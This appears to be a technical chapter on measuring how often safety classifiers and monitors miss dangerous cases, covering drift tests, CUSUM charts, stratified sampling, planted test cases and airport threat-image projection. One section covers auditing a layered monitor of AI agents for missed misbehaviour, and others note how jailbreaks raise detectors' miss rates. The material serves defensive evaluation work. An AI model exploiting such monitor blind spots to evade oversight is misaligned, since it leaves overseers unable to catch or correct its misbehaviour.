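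The classifier's precision fell from 78% to a low of 64% and ended at 69%. Its miss rate rose from about 17% to 27%. KS tests on the three most influential inputs detected no change, and neither did a method that checks combinations of inputs. A third check, which looked for the largest change in any of 22 inputs, raised an alarm at 14 of the 21 points measured. But it had already raised alarms while precision was still at its original level, and its alarms did not follow the size of the change, so an operator would have had no reason to treat the later alarms differently from the early ones.

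Lafrance and colleagues designed the simulation so that the inputs would not change, so it does not show how often this happens in practice. It does show how little labels help if they come late. The team assumed 300 cases a day and an alarm when precision fell by more than five points:

| Delay before labels arrive | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | Step 6, about day 10 |
| One week | Step 10, about day 17 |
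| One month | None by the end of the simulation, about day 33 |
| One year | None by the end of the simulation |

If labels arrived a month late, the ones that set off the first alarm on day 10 would arrive around day 40, after the whole decline. With a one-year delay, the classifier would run degraded for most of that year.

Lafrance and colleagues propose using such simulations before deployment to find which relations a model depends on. Precision stayed above 70% until the link for the most influential input had weakened by about a third (plausible range 21% to 44%). Weakening the links for the next four most influential inputs did not push precision below 70%. An operator would then know which relation to check with early labels. The approach requires someone to think of the change in advance, which is easier for changes in employee behaviour than for new methods of attack.

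A drift detector can also raise an alarm when the model's performance has barely changed. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) found this in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They tested a model that detects 14 kinds of abnormality, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 arrived, from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. A drift detector that combined the images with the model's outputs went off during the first wave, with some delay, but the model's AUC, averaged over the 14 abnormalities, hardly changed.

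An operator who took the model out of service at that alarm would have lost a tool that still worked as well as before on average. But when the team artificially changed the mix of patients, average measures moved by less than 3%, while measures for single abnormalities were more sensitive. A stable average could therefore hide worse performance on one disease.

The detector's sensitivity also varied in ways the team couldn't explain. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 the increase had to reach 30%. Sensitivity also depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images in each set, the detector found a 40% increase in the share of men, but with 500 it found no increase of any size. A large radiology provider might collect 4,000 chest X-rays in days and a small one in months, so the small provider could learn of a change long after it began.

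Kore and colleagues recommend using a drift alarm as a trigger to collect labels and test the model again. This is the right use for an alarm, because alarms can be a very poor indicator of changes in performance. But an operator that collects labels only after an alarm would have missed the decline in the simulation by Lafrance and colleagues, so some labelling has to continue even when there is no alarm.

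### The problem of looking every day

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. That is for one test. If an operator runs it every day on new data, the chance of at least one false drift alarm in n days is

1 − 0.95^n

which is 79% after 30 days and practically 100% after a year. The operator should expect about 18 false drift alarms a year. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) makes the same point about daily checks of a model's confidence. Testing many inputs adds to the problem. With 14 independent inputs, the chance of a false drift alarm is 51% on the first day.

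The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For a year of daily tests, each test would use a 0.014% level, and the monitor would miss many real changes. Singh reports that correcting for the number of inputs substantially reduces false drift alarms. But in the detailed results, the number of days with a false alarm is the same with and without the correction at every batch size, so the experiment is not good evidence for that benefit.

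A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart uses the data more efficiently. It adds up evidence over time instead of judging each day separately, so it can detect a small but lasting change. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) used such charts to monitor two commercial AI products that read chest X-rays. They used each patient's age and sex to calculate the expected probability of a positive output for each scan. One chart looked for a doubling of the odds of a positive output, and another for a halving.

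For the first chart, a positive output adds ln(2 / (1 + p)) to a running total, and a negative output adds ln(1 / (1 + p)), which is below zero. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long run of negative outputs doesn't delay a later alarm. If p is 10%, each positive output adds 0.60 and each negative one subtracts 0.095. As long as 10% of outputs are positive, the total falls by 0.026 per scan on average and stays near zero. If the odds double, 18% of outputs are positive and the total rises by 0.031 per scan on average. With an alarm limit of 4, the chart would signal an alarm after about 130 scans.

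The corresponding chart for a halving of the odds would take about 270 scans with the same limit. For a barrier model, a drop in positive outputs is usually more worrying than a rise, but here it takes twice as long to detect. The drop may also just mean that fewer patients are ill.

Luis and colleagues set the limit for each chart by simulating 5,000 streams without a change and choosing the value that about 5% of them crossed. Most outputs stayed stable, and the charts recorded few changes. The results come from only one of the two hospital organisations because the system kept raw data for only 30 days and the team extracted the other organisation's data too late. An operator that wants to investigate a slow decline has to keep its scores for much longer.

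A monitor also has to watch for change in the right direction. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) used CUSUM charts to compare an image classifier's confidence with the correct answers after a new type of object appeared. Only two of the four one-sided charts detected the problem, because the other two were set for changes in the opposite direction.

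Leong's simulations suggest how much accumulating evidence over many prompts can help detect weak signals. When 12% of prompts changed, a CUSUM chart detected the change in every run, after 88 prompts on average, while the KS monitor detected it in 55% of runs and took 1,421 prompts. The chart could also detect a change in 4% of prompts, after about 930. But the simulated scores followed a simple bell curve, and each detector started at the moment of the change. On the mixed harmless traffic, the CUSUM chart's false drift alarm rate was near 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong did not find out why. An operator should test a CUSUM chart on its own traffic before relying on it.

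Simulated limits and the KS alarm level don't hold indefinitely. If 5% of streams cross a limit within three months, most may cross it within several years. Tests that are valid at any time solve this by limiting the chance of ever raising a false drift alarm, however long the monitor runs and however often someone looks.

One such test works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. It starts with a stake of 1 and updates the stake W after each score s:

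W_new = W_old × (1 + λ × (s − μ))

Here μ is the average score when nothing has changed, and λ is the size of the bet, which the test must set before the score arrives. If μ is 0.10 and λ is 2, a score of 0.60 doubles the stake and a score of 0.05 reduces it by 10%. The bet is fair as long as the average score stays at μ. A gambler who starts a fair game with one coin has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20, so setting the alarm at W = 20 gives at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false drift alarm.

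The guarantee depends on knowing μ exactly. When Leong estimated it from 500 scores, the false drift alarm rate in simulated streams rose from at most 0.8% to between 1.0% and 4.5%. With the same 500 reference scores, the test also took longer than the KS monitor to detect a sudden change, averaging 35.7 prompts compared with 27.5. A related test had a false drift alarm rate of at most 1% on all four classifiers. But when the share of changed prompts rose gradually to 20%, it detected only 13% of the changes in one classifier's scores, while KS detected 97%.

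More basically, the guarantee applies only while nothing changes, and real traffic always changes. School holidays, news events and new products all affect what people ask a chatbot. Given enough data, a sensitive test will detect these harmless changes and raise alarms that are correct but useless. For long deployments, Leong recommends updating the reference regularly. That reduces such alarms, but it brings back the problem that a moving reference can hide a slow decline. Also keeping the original reference and comparing against it every few months would limit that risk.

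How many false drift alarms an operator can accept depends on how much work each one creates. Suppose the chatbot company responds to every drift alarm with two extra reviewer shifts of labelling. Eighteen false alarms a year would take 36 shifts, less than 0.5% of the roughly 7,750 it already needs for flagged requests, so it can use a sensitive monitor. A hospital that adds nursing rounds at every drift alarm would need a monitor that raises far fewer false alarms.

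## Estimating missed cases from labelled samples

The chatbot company's reviewers read and label about 5,100 flagged requests a day. The company can use these labels to count false alarms but not misses, which are among the roughly 995,000 unflagged requests that nobody reads. To estimate the miss rate, reviewers have to read some of those too.

### Random samples and the elusion test

The simplest method is to label a random sample of the unflagged requests. If N requests went unflagged and reviewers find k missed ones among n labels, the estimated number of misses is

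N × k / n

The classifier misses 5 dangerous requests a day. Labelling 2,000 unflagged requests a day, at two minutes each, would keep eight reviewers busy for a full shift. They would find an average of 2,000 × 5 / 995,000 ≈ 0.01 misses a day, or about one every hundred days.

A sample without any misses is weak evidence that the classifier works. If n randomly chosen unflagged requests contain no misses, the true share of misses among all unflagged requests could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit at 95% confidence). For a day's sample of 2,000 labels, that limit is 0.15%, or about 1,490 misses a day. The classifier catches 95 a day, so its miss rate could be as high as 94%. To show that the classifier meets its 10% limit, the reviewers would need about 283,000 labels in a row without a miss, which would take more than four months. Even a classifier that misses only 5% would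 pass that test just one time in four.

Random samples are much more useful where misses are common. In US lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, often from a collection of millions. Software ranks the documents, and lawyers read only those at the top. They then label a random sample of the unread documents to estimate elusion, the share of unread documents that are relevant. Lawyers call this an elusion test.

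Suppose the lawyers found 90,000 relevant documents and left 800,000 unread. If 20 of 2,000 documents sampled from the unread set are relevant, elusion (the share of unread documents that are relevant) is estimated at 1%. That implies about 8,000 missed documents and a miss rate of 8,000 / 98,000, or about 8%. If the lawyers had found only 4,000 relevant documents, the same elusion would imply a miss rate of about 67%. A low elusion figure therefore doesn't show that the miss rate is low. For example, if the chatbot company's classifier missed half of all dangerous requests, its elusion would still be only 0.005%.

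In January 2018, the federal court in Chicago hearing the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust case ordered a stricter version of the test. The sample had to include 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that the software had excluded from review. An expert then had to label all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. This prevents the expert from assuming that a document the software excluded must be irrelevant, and also reveals errors by the first reviewers.

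### Sampling just below the threshold

Banks look for missed cases just below their alert thresholds, a practice called below-the-line testing. For example, a bank's monitoring system might raise an alert when a customer deposits more than $9,000 in cash within a week. To test that threshold, analysts investigate a sample of customers who deposited between $7,000 and $9,000 and raised no alert. If many of them are suspicious, the bank lowers the threshold. This is efficient because cases just below a threshold are the most likely to have been missed, but it can't find a money launderer whose method doesn't involve cash deposits.

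The chatbot company can do the same with its scores. Suppose the top-scoring 1% of unflagged requests, about 9,950 a day, contains 4 of the 5 misses. Labelling a random 2,000 of these each day would find 2,000 × 4 / 9,950 ≈ 0.8 misses a day, 80 times as many as labelling 2,000 drawn from all unflagged requests, so reviewers would soon have real examples to study.

They would not have an estimate of the miss rate, however, because the fifth miss is outside the group they sample. The company therefore has to label some of the other requests too and weight each result by the number of requests it represents. If reviewers label 1,600 of the top 9,950 requests, each label represents about 6.2 requests. If they label 400 of the other 985,050, each label represents about 2,463. The weighted count of misses averages 4 a day for the top group and 1 for the rest. The total is unbiased, meaning it is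 right on average over many samples.

An unbiased estimate can still vary widely from day to day. The table compares ways to divide 2,000 labels. The standard deviation is the typical distance between one day's estimate and the average estimate.

| Labels in the top 1% | Labels in the rest | Misses found per day | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,980 | 0.01 | 5 | 50 |
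| 335 | 1,665 | 0.14 | 5 | 27 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 0.64 | 5 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.80 | 4 | 4 |

The first row divides the labels in the same proportions as a random sample. Moving 1,600 labels to the top group finds 64 times as many misses but makes the estimated total no more precise, because on the rare day when reviewers find a miss in the rest, the estimate jumps by 2,463. The second row gives the most precise unbiased estimate. Misses are about 400 times as common in the top group, so the best division samples that group at about 20 times the rate of the rest, since 20 is the square root of 400. A company would have to guess this ratio from earlier labels.

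Even with the best division, the company has to pool its results across days. After 30 days, it could usually distinguish 50 misses a day from 5 if the misses were spread across the scores in the same way, but it could not reliably distinguish 10 from 5.

The last row is the most dangerous, even though it looks the most precise. Suppose a new attack adds 45 misses a day, all with very low scores, like most of the successful attacks that Leong collected. A company that labels only the top group would keep estimating 4 misses a day indefinitely. If it also used 400 labels outside that group, its reviewers would find one of the new attacks after about 54 days on average, or after about 13 days with 1,665 labels. Some labels therefore always have to come from a random sample of the low-scoring requests.

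### Stratified importance sampling

Dividing the requests into two groups is a crude way to use the scores. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, study a finer method for teams that send cases to labellers in a single batch. The two researchers, who work at Amazon, combine two older techniques. Stratified sampling divides the cases into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. Importance sampling draws the cases that are more likely to be errors more often, then gives them less weight. Their estimate of the error rate is

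Σ_j w_j × (1 / n_j) × Σ_k z_k × (p_k / q_k)

The first sum is over the strata. Stratum j contains a share w_j of all cases and receives n_j labels. The second sum is over the labelled cases in that stratum. For each labelled case k, z_k is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, p_k is the chance of picking the case in a uniform draw from the stratum, and q_k is the chance of picking it in the draw the team actually made.

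Suppose a stratum holds 20% of all cases, and the team labels 10 cases from it and finds one error. The team was five times as likely to draw that case as it would have been in a uniform draw, so the case counts as a fifth of an error. The estimated error rate in the stratum is 0.2 / 10 = 2%, and the stratum adds 0.2 × 2% = 0.4% to the estimated overall error rate.

The weights remove the bias because case k is drawn with probability q_k and contributes z_k × p_k / q_k when drawn. The q_k cancels, so the expected average is the stratum's true error rate. This fails if q_k is zero for a case the model got wrong, because that case can never enter the sample. If q_k is very small, one error can dominate the estimate. Making a fixed share of the draws uniform guards against both problems. If that share is 10%, no error can count for more than ten times what it would in a uniform sample.

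Marsigli and Lopez de Haro set q_k by raising a score, such as the model's uncertainty about the case, to a power between 0.25 and 1. With a power of 0.5, a case whose score is 100 times as high is ten times as likely to enter the sample. A power below 1 limits the damage when the score predicts errors poorly.

The method was tested on six labelled datasets by hiding the labels and repeatedly drawing samples. The table shows relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error of an estimate from a random sample divided by that of the method's estimate, with the same number of labels. A value of 6 means a random sample would need about six times as many labels to be equally precise.

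| Data | Model's error rate | Labels | Stratified only | Importance only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer records | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit card defaults | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Industrial system | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
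| Industrial system | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The gains are largest where errors are rare, which is encouraging for barrier models. On the breast cancer records, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the score was a poor guide, but adding strata more than made up for the loss. The two small losses to importance sampling in the table are within the margin of error. The combined method also did worse on a second set of handwritten digits with 80 labels, at 2.20 against 3.44. The size of that loss is unclear because the paper's appendix gives 1.65 instead of 3.44.

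Adaptive importance sampling uses the first labels to decide which cases to label next. On MNIST, its relative efficiency was 10.31 with 100 labels and 12.82 with 1,400, compared with 8.97 and 9.27 for the combined method. The adaptive method requires several rounds of labelling, which may not suit a company that sends out one batch a week.

These results are examples from a larger set of combinations of strata and scores. A company without labels could not know which combination would work best on its own traffic, so it should expect smaller gains than the best ones in the table.

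The chatbot company would also have to apply the formula to the unflagged requests alone, where every error is a miss. The formula counts every kind of error, so if it were applied to all requests, false alarms would obscure the misses, as they do in overall accuracy. Misses among the unflagged requests are nearly 900 times rarer than errors in the industrial system, and the experiments do not show how much the method helps at such low rates.

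The other change is that Marsigli and Lopez de Haro assign labels to each stratum in proportion to its size, because the best division depends on error rates that nobody knows before labelling. They prove that their method can do worse than importance sampling alone when importance sampling would have put more labels in the strata where labels reduce uncertainty most. If the chatbot company used the top 1% as a stratum, proportional division would give that stratum only 20 of 2,000 labels, as in the first row of the earlier table. The company should either choose a better division or form the strata from something else, such as language or product, and use the scores only within them.

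### Auditing a monitor of AI agents

Operators of AI agents also have trouble estimating how much their monitors miss. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how often its monitor of internal agents missed misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic. The company said measuring this would take more targeted tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the monitor.

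OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a layered monitor that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The evaluation methods OpenAI lists include audits of current internal traffic, red-teaming, and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Of these, only audits can estimate how much misbehaviour the monitor misses in ordinary use, because the others use cases that somebody selected or made.

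A layered monitor makes such an audit fairly easy, because the next layer can label the sample. Suppose the first layer examines 1,000,000 agent actions a day and flags 10,000. The operator sends those to the second layer along with a random 2% of the remaining 990,000, or 19,800 actions. Each problem found in the random sample represents about 50 among the unflagged actions. If the second layer finds 3 in that sample, the estimate is 150 missed problems a day, with a plausible range of about 30 to 440.

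People would need 660 hours to label that sample at two minutes per action, so a model has to do most of it. The estimate then depends on that model's accuracy. If the second layer recognises 80% of the problems it examines, the first layer missed about 190 problems rather than 150. The audit adds little direct protection because each missed problem has only a 2% chance of being examined again.

An operator may also search for misses instead of sampling them. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find conversations that are especially useful for safety evaluation. Such searches can supply examples for training and testing, but the operator can't convert the number of cases found into a miss rate without knowing how likely the search was to find each one.

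### The audit of Epic's sepsis alert

Hospitals have an advantage over the chatbot company because their records eventually show what happened to patients who set off no alert. The best-known audit of this kind concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold a model that calculated a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although there was little independent evidence of how well it worked.

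In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues examined 38,455 adult hospitalisations in the University of Michigan's hospital system between December 2018 and October 2019. They applied the same criteria for sepsis to every record, regardless of the model's score, and ignored scores from after sepsis began. They counted a patient as flagged if the score reached 6, a threshold within the range recommended by Epic, the model's developer.

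| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a miss rate of 67%. It also flagged 18% of all hospitalisations, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. A review of the flagged patients alone would have revealed the false alarms but not the missed cases. Elusion, the share of unflagged patients who had sepsis, was only 5.4% despite the high miss rate, because only 7% of all patients had sepsis.

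The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic's documentation gave 0.76 to 0.83. To see what the alerts would have added to ordinary care, Wong and colleagues also counted the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and clinicians had not given antibiotics in time. There were only 183, or 7% of the patients with sepsis. Epic objected that the study was hypothetical and ignored the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. The study covered only one hospital system, but a different threshold could not have raised the AUC.

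Epic later revised the model. In *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, an article for the health news outlet STAT, Ross (2022) reported that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and had made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders. Epic also now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

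The antibiotic orders matter because a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the original model depended on such clues in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Its AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the team also left out predictions made after clinicians had begun tests or treatment for sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing. The data predate Epic's changes, so we can't tell from them whether the revised model does better.

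An alert with a high miss rate can still help some patients. In a randomised trial published by Tarabichi and colleagues in 2022, patients at a Cleveland emergency department received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when staff could see the Epic model's alerts and 3.0 hours when they could not. This supports using the alert as an aid, but it doesn't justify checking unflagged patients less.

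### Late labels and labels changed by the barrier

Late labels can delay an alarm, as in the simulation by Lafrance and colleagues. They can also make the miss rate look too low, because the obvious cases tend to be confirmed first. Suppose a month has 100 dangerous cases. After a week, 60 are known and the model missed 6 of them, so the miss rate looks like 10%. If the model also missed 14 of the other 40, the final rate is 20%. An operator who compares this month's early labels with last month's complete ones would see an improvement that did not happen. Comparing each month's cases after the same waiting time avoids this.

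A barrier that works can also change the labels used to evaluate it. Suppose 100 patients on a ward are about to deteriorate and a monitor flags 80 of them. Treatment prevents 40 of those 80 from deteriorating. The records then show 60 patients who deteriorated, including the 20 the monitor missed, so its miss rate appears to be 33% instead of 20%. If better treatment saved 60 patients, the apparent miss rate would rise to 50%, and those 60 patients would appear in the records as false alarms.

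Running the model silently before launch avoids this problem because nobody acts on its alerts. The hospital gets a clean starting figure but no information about later changes. After launch, clinicians can judge whether a patient was in danger from the data available at the time, instead of relying on the outcome. Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would also give clean labels, but it could harm those patients. The chatbot company has an easier task because reviewers can label the text of a request whether or not the classifier blocked it.

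Bias can also make the model's miss rate look too low. Doctors may order more tests for patients the monitor has flagged, and so find diseases that go undiagnosed in others. Some of the model's misses then appear in the records as healthy patients. Having experts review a random sample of flagged and unflagged patients without seeing the alerts, as in the Chicago court's order, reduces this bias, but the experts still lack the results of tests that were never done.

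### Reviewers' mistakes and AI labellers

When misses are rare, the estimate is extremely sensitive to reviewers' mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless requests as dangerous, a random sample of 2,000 requests a day produces about 2 false finds and 0.01 real ones. Scaling these up to the whole pile gives an estimate of about 1,000 misses a day when there are 5. A second reviewer should therefore check every find, which takes only a few minutes a day. The second reviewer won't see dangerous requests that the first marked as harmless, so the company also needs to know how often that happens.

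Language models can label far more cases than people can, but they make mistakes as well. A small set of human labels can correct for those mistakes if people label a random sample of the same cases. The corrected estimate is

(AI's rate in the large sample) + (human rate − AI's rate in the small sample)

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) describe the general method in *Prediction-powered inference*. Suppose a hospital asks a language model to read 100,000 records of patients who set off no alert, and the model marks 3.0% of them as missed deteriorations. Clinicians read a random 1,000 of the same records and mark 40, while the model marked 31. Adding the difference of 0.9 percentage points to the model's 3.0% gives a corrected estimate of 3.9%.

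If the clinicians and the AI disagreed on 15 of the 1,000 records, the margin of error is about 0.8 points. With the human labels alone, it would be 1.2 points, and the hospital would need about 2,500 human labels to match the precision of the corrected estimate. The correction remains valid even if the AI labels badly, but more disagreement makes it less precise. The human labels have to be correct, because any error the clinicians share carries over into the estimate.

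The correction is much weaker for the chatbot company, because an AI labeller may miss the same attacks as the classifier, especially if the two were trained on similar data. Suppose the labeller checks all 995,000 unflagged requests each day and finds 4 of the 5 attack requests that the classifier missed, and human reviewers remove its false finds. If a new attack then adds 40 requests a day that neither model recognises, the labeller still finds 4, and only the random sample reviewed by humans can reveal the additional misses. Reviewing 2,000 random requests a day, humans would take about 12 days on average to find one that both models had missed.

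## Testing the barrier with planted cases

Random samples of live traffic contain few misses when danger is rare, so an operator can supply dangerous cases itself. A planted case is one whose correct answer the operator already knows, inserted to check whether the barrier responds, much as test gas is used to check a gas detector.

A planted case should follow the same route as a real one. At the chatbot company, a tester would write a request that meets the written definition of danger and send it through the website or app from an ordinary-looking account. The request has to reach the classifier, get a high score, appear on a reviewer's screen and be blocked before the hold expires. The heartbeat case described earlier follows the same route, but it is deliberately easy and shows only that the route works. Planted cases vary in kind and difficulty, so an operator can use them to estimate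 a miss rate.

Suppose the company sends 200 planted requests, spread over its routes in the same proportions as real traffic. The earlier chain calculation implies that about 12 would bypass the classifier on the old app, and the classifier would miss about 9 of the rest. Reviewers would dismiss about 18 of the flagged requests, and about 3 blocks would come too late. The barrier would stop about 157. If each step writes to a log, the company can see at which step each of the others got through.

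Anthropic once ran such a test by accident. It had built a classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to flag conversations about developing nuclear weapons. Some Anthropic testers, who did not know the classifier was in use, sent deliberately worrying prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged those prompts. The episode is good evidence that flagging worked on live traffic, but it can't be used to calculate a miss rate because Anthropic gives no counts.

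Before that, Anthropic had tested the classifier on hundreds of computer-generated prompts. It caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones, raised no false alarms and classified 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Those figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were dangerous, whereas such conversations are rare in real use. On live traffic, the classifier did raise false alarms, for example on conversations about news from the Middle East. Planted cases work well for measuring misses, but reviewers' labels on real flagged traffic give a better estimate of the false alarm rate.

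### Threat image projection at airports

Airports already test their baggage screeners with planted threats. Screeners search X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which almost never appear. Threat image projection (TIP) software adds a stored X-ray image of a threat to the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds or fails to respond, a message reveals the planted threat. The system records each screener's hit rate, the share of planted threats they found. At many European airports, screeners whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

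European Union (2023) rules for these systems require that screeners get no hint of a planted threat before the message appears, that the threats turn up in varied positions, and that only authorised people manage the system. Systems that show a complete image of a different bag with a threat inside must have a library large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same image again within 12 months.

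Planting threats also changes how people perform. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which people found targets less often when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects and decided sooner that nothing was there. A classifier doesn't do this, but its reviewers may, since only about 1.9% of the requests they see at the chatbot company are dangerous. A company that stopped planting cases could make its reviewers somewhat less vigilant as well as lose its measurement of the barrier.

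The hit rate is more useful when the planted threats are realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. In some of these, the threat seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. Others showed a threat where no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share judged unrealistic was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inside bags.

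Screeners at that airport found 88% of planted threats on average, and Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that this probably overstates the hit rate for real threats. They still consider the rate useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on TIP also do well on a certification test. Similarly, a rise in misses on planted requests from 5% to 10% is a strong warning even if the miss rate on real attacks was never exactly 5%.

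*Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found simpler problems. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, had switched TIP off for long periods on new X-ray machines because of incompatible software. Nearly 14% of airports reported no TIP results for all of 2013. Some had no commercial flights, but TSA could not say how many, and it had no process for checking whether every airport had reported. A company that plants cases needs to count them as carefully as real traffic, because a test that has stopped produces no bad results to alert anyone.

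TSA also runs covert tests, in which people carry prohibited items through checkpoints. Local staff organised about 6,500 of these a year. When a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than the local results had suggested. TSA suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and officials at 7 of the 10 airports that GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise. The gap narrowed after TSA shared the contractor's findings with the airports. The team that runs a barrier model should likewise not be the only one that tests it.

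Some airports use auto-clear software, which passes simple, harmless-looking images without showing them to a screener. The European rules forbid it to clear an image that contains a planted threat. If the software does this by checking whether TIP has added something, every planted threat reaches a screener, while a real one might not. The hit rate then measures only the screeners' performance. To test the whole barrier, the operator would have to record what the software would have decided without that check.

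### How many cases a test needs

If the miss rate is p and the planted cases are independent, the chance that the barrier catches all n of them is

(1 − p)^n

A barrier that misses 1% or more of dangerous cases has at most a 4.9% chance of catching all 300 planted cases. If it does catch all 300, its miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For the chatbot company's limit of 10%, 29 planted cases without a miss are enough, while a random sample of unflagged requests would need 283,000 labels. Planted cases require far fewer labels because every one of them is dangerous.

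But a classifier with a miss rate of 5% would get through 29 cases without a miss only 23% of the time. A more practical test uses more cases and allows some misses. If an alarm goes off at c or more misses among n cases, its probability is

Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = c to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. The table gives the results for a healthy classifier and for one that has reached the limit.

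| Planted cases | Alarm at | Chance of an alarm at a 5% miss rate | Chance of an alarm at a 10% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 or more misses | 4% | 38% |
| 100 | 10 or more | 3% | 55% |
| 200 | 16 or more | 4% | 86% |
| 400 | 28 or more | 5% | 98% |

With 50 cases, the test would usually fail to detect a doubling of the miss rate. With 200, it would fail to detect it about one time in seven, and two tests in a row would both fail to detect it only 2% of the time. If the company ran the 200-case test weekly on a healthy classifier, it would get two or three false alarms a year. Reviewers would see about 190 extra requests a week, which would add a little over six hours of work to the 170 hours a day they already spend on real requests.

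The company has to count misses separately for each subgroup. If the 200 cases cover ten languages equally, each language has 20. If the barrier misses none of the 20, the upper bound on its miss rate for that language is about 14%, within the company's subgroup limit of 20%. A single miss raises the bound to about 22%, so the company would have to collect more cases before drawing a conclusion.

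All these figures assume that the cases are independent. Planted cases often aren't, because testers tend to write one attack and then produce dozens of variants. The roughly 3,000 jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues drew from 76 originals are an extreme example. If a detector caught 3,000 independent cases without a miss, its miss rate would be below about 0.1%. But if it always catches either every variant of an original or none of them, the 3,000 cases count as only 76, and the bound rises to 3.9%. The company should therefore report the number of distinct attacks in its test as well as the number of cases.

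### How often to test

A hardware proof test gets its interval from a constant failure rate, which doesn't suit a classifier. An operator can instead use the speed at which the miss rate has risen in the past. If the rise is steady, the time until the miss rate reaches its limit is

(limit − current miss rate) / (rise per month)

The miss rate of the detector that Piet and colleagues left unchanged rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months, or about 0.59 percentage points a month. At that rate, it would have crossed a 1% limit in about six weeks, while the chatbot company's classifier would take more than eight months to go from 5% to 10%. The margin below the limit therefore matters as much as the speed of decay.

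Six weeks is too long an interval for the stricter limit, because the operator also needs time to respond. If retraining takes two weeks, a test has to find the problem by week four. A single test may also fail to find it. With 300 planted cases and an alarm at three or more misses, a detector whose miss rate has just reached 1% would set off the alarm only 58% of the time. Testing every two weeks would give the operator several chances to find the problem.

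The decline may also not follow a straight line. Piet and colleagues plotted averages over 28 days, so a sudden jump would look like a gradual climb. The way they built the data also favours slow change, because each day's mix of jailbreaks depended on votes on a website, and they assumed that vote counts changed at a steady rate between archived copies of the site. Their data also leave out determined opponents, who could raise the miss rate within days by using a new technique, as in the earlier example of a jump from 5% to 30%.

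The calculation helps set the longest interval an operator should accept between tests. The operator should also run extra tests after any event that could cause a jump, such as a new model version, a new product or a published attack. After a few rounds of testing, the operator can replace the borrowed speed with one measured from its own results.

### Fixed sets and evolving sets

An operator who repeats a fixed set of test cases will not find attacks newer than the set, however often the tests run. For new attacks, the relevant interval is the time between additions to the set.

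A fixed set is still important because its cases never change, so a different result must come from a change in the system, such as a new threshold or a faulty update. A single changed verdict can be enough to start an investigation. An evolving set can pick up changes outside the system, but its results are harder to compare over time. For example, when almost every screener finds a TIP image, TSA replaces it with a harder one. If TSA replaced many images at once, the average hit rate would fall even if the screeners were as good as before.

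| | Fixed regression set | Evolving set |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | The same cases every time | New cases from incidents and testers |
| Likely reasons for a worse result | A change in the model, its settings or the people around it | The same, or new kinds of attack, or harder cases |
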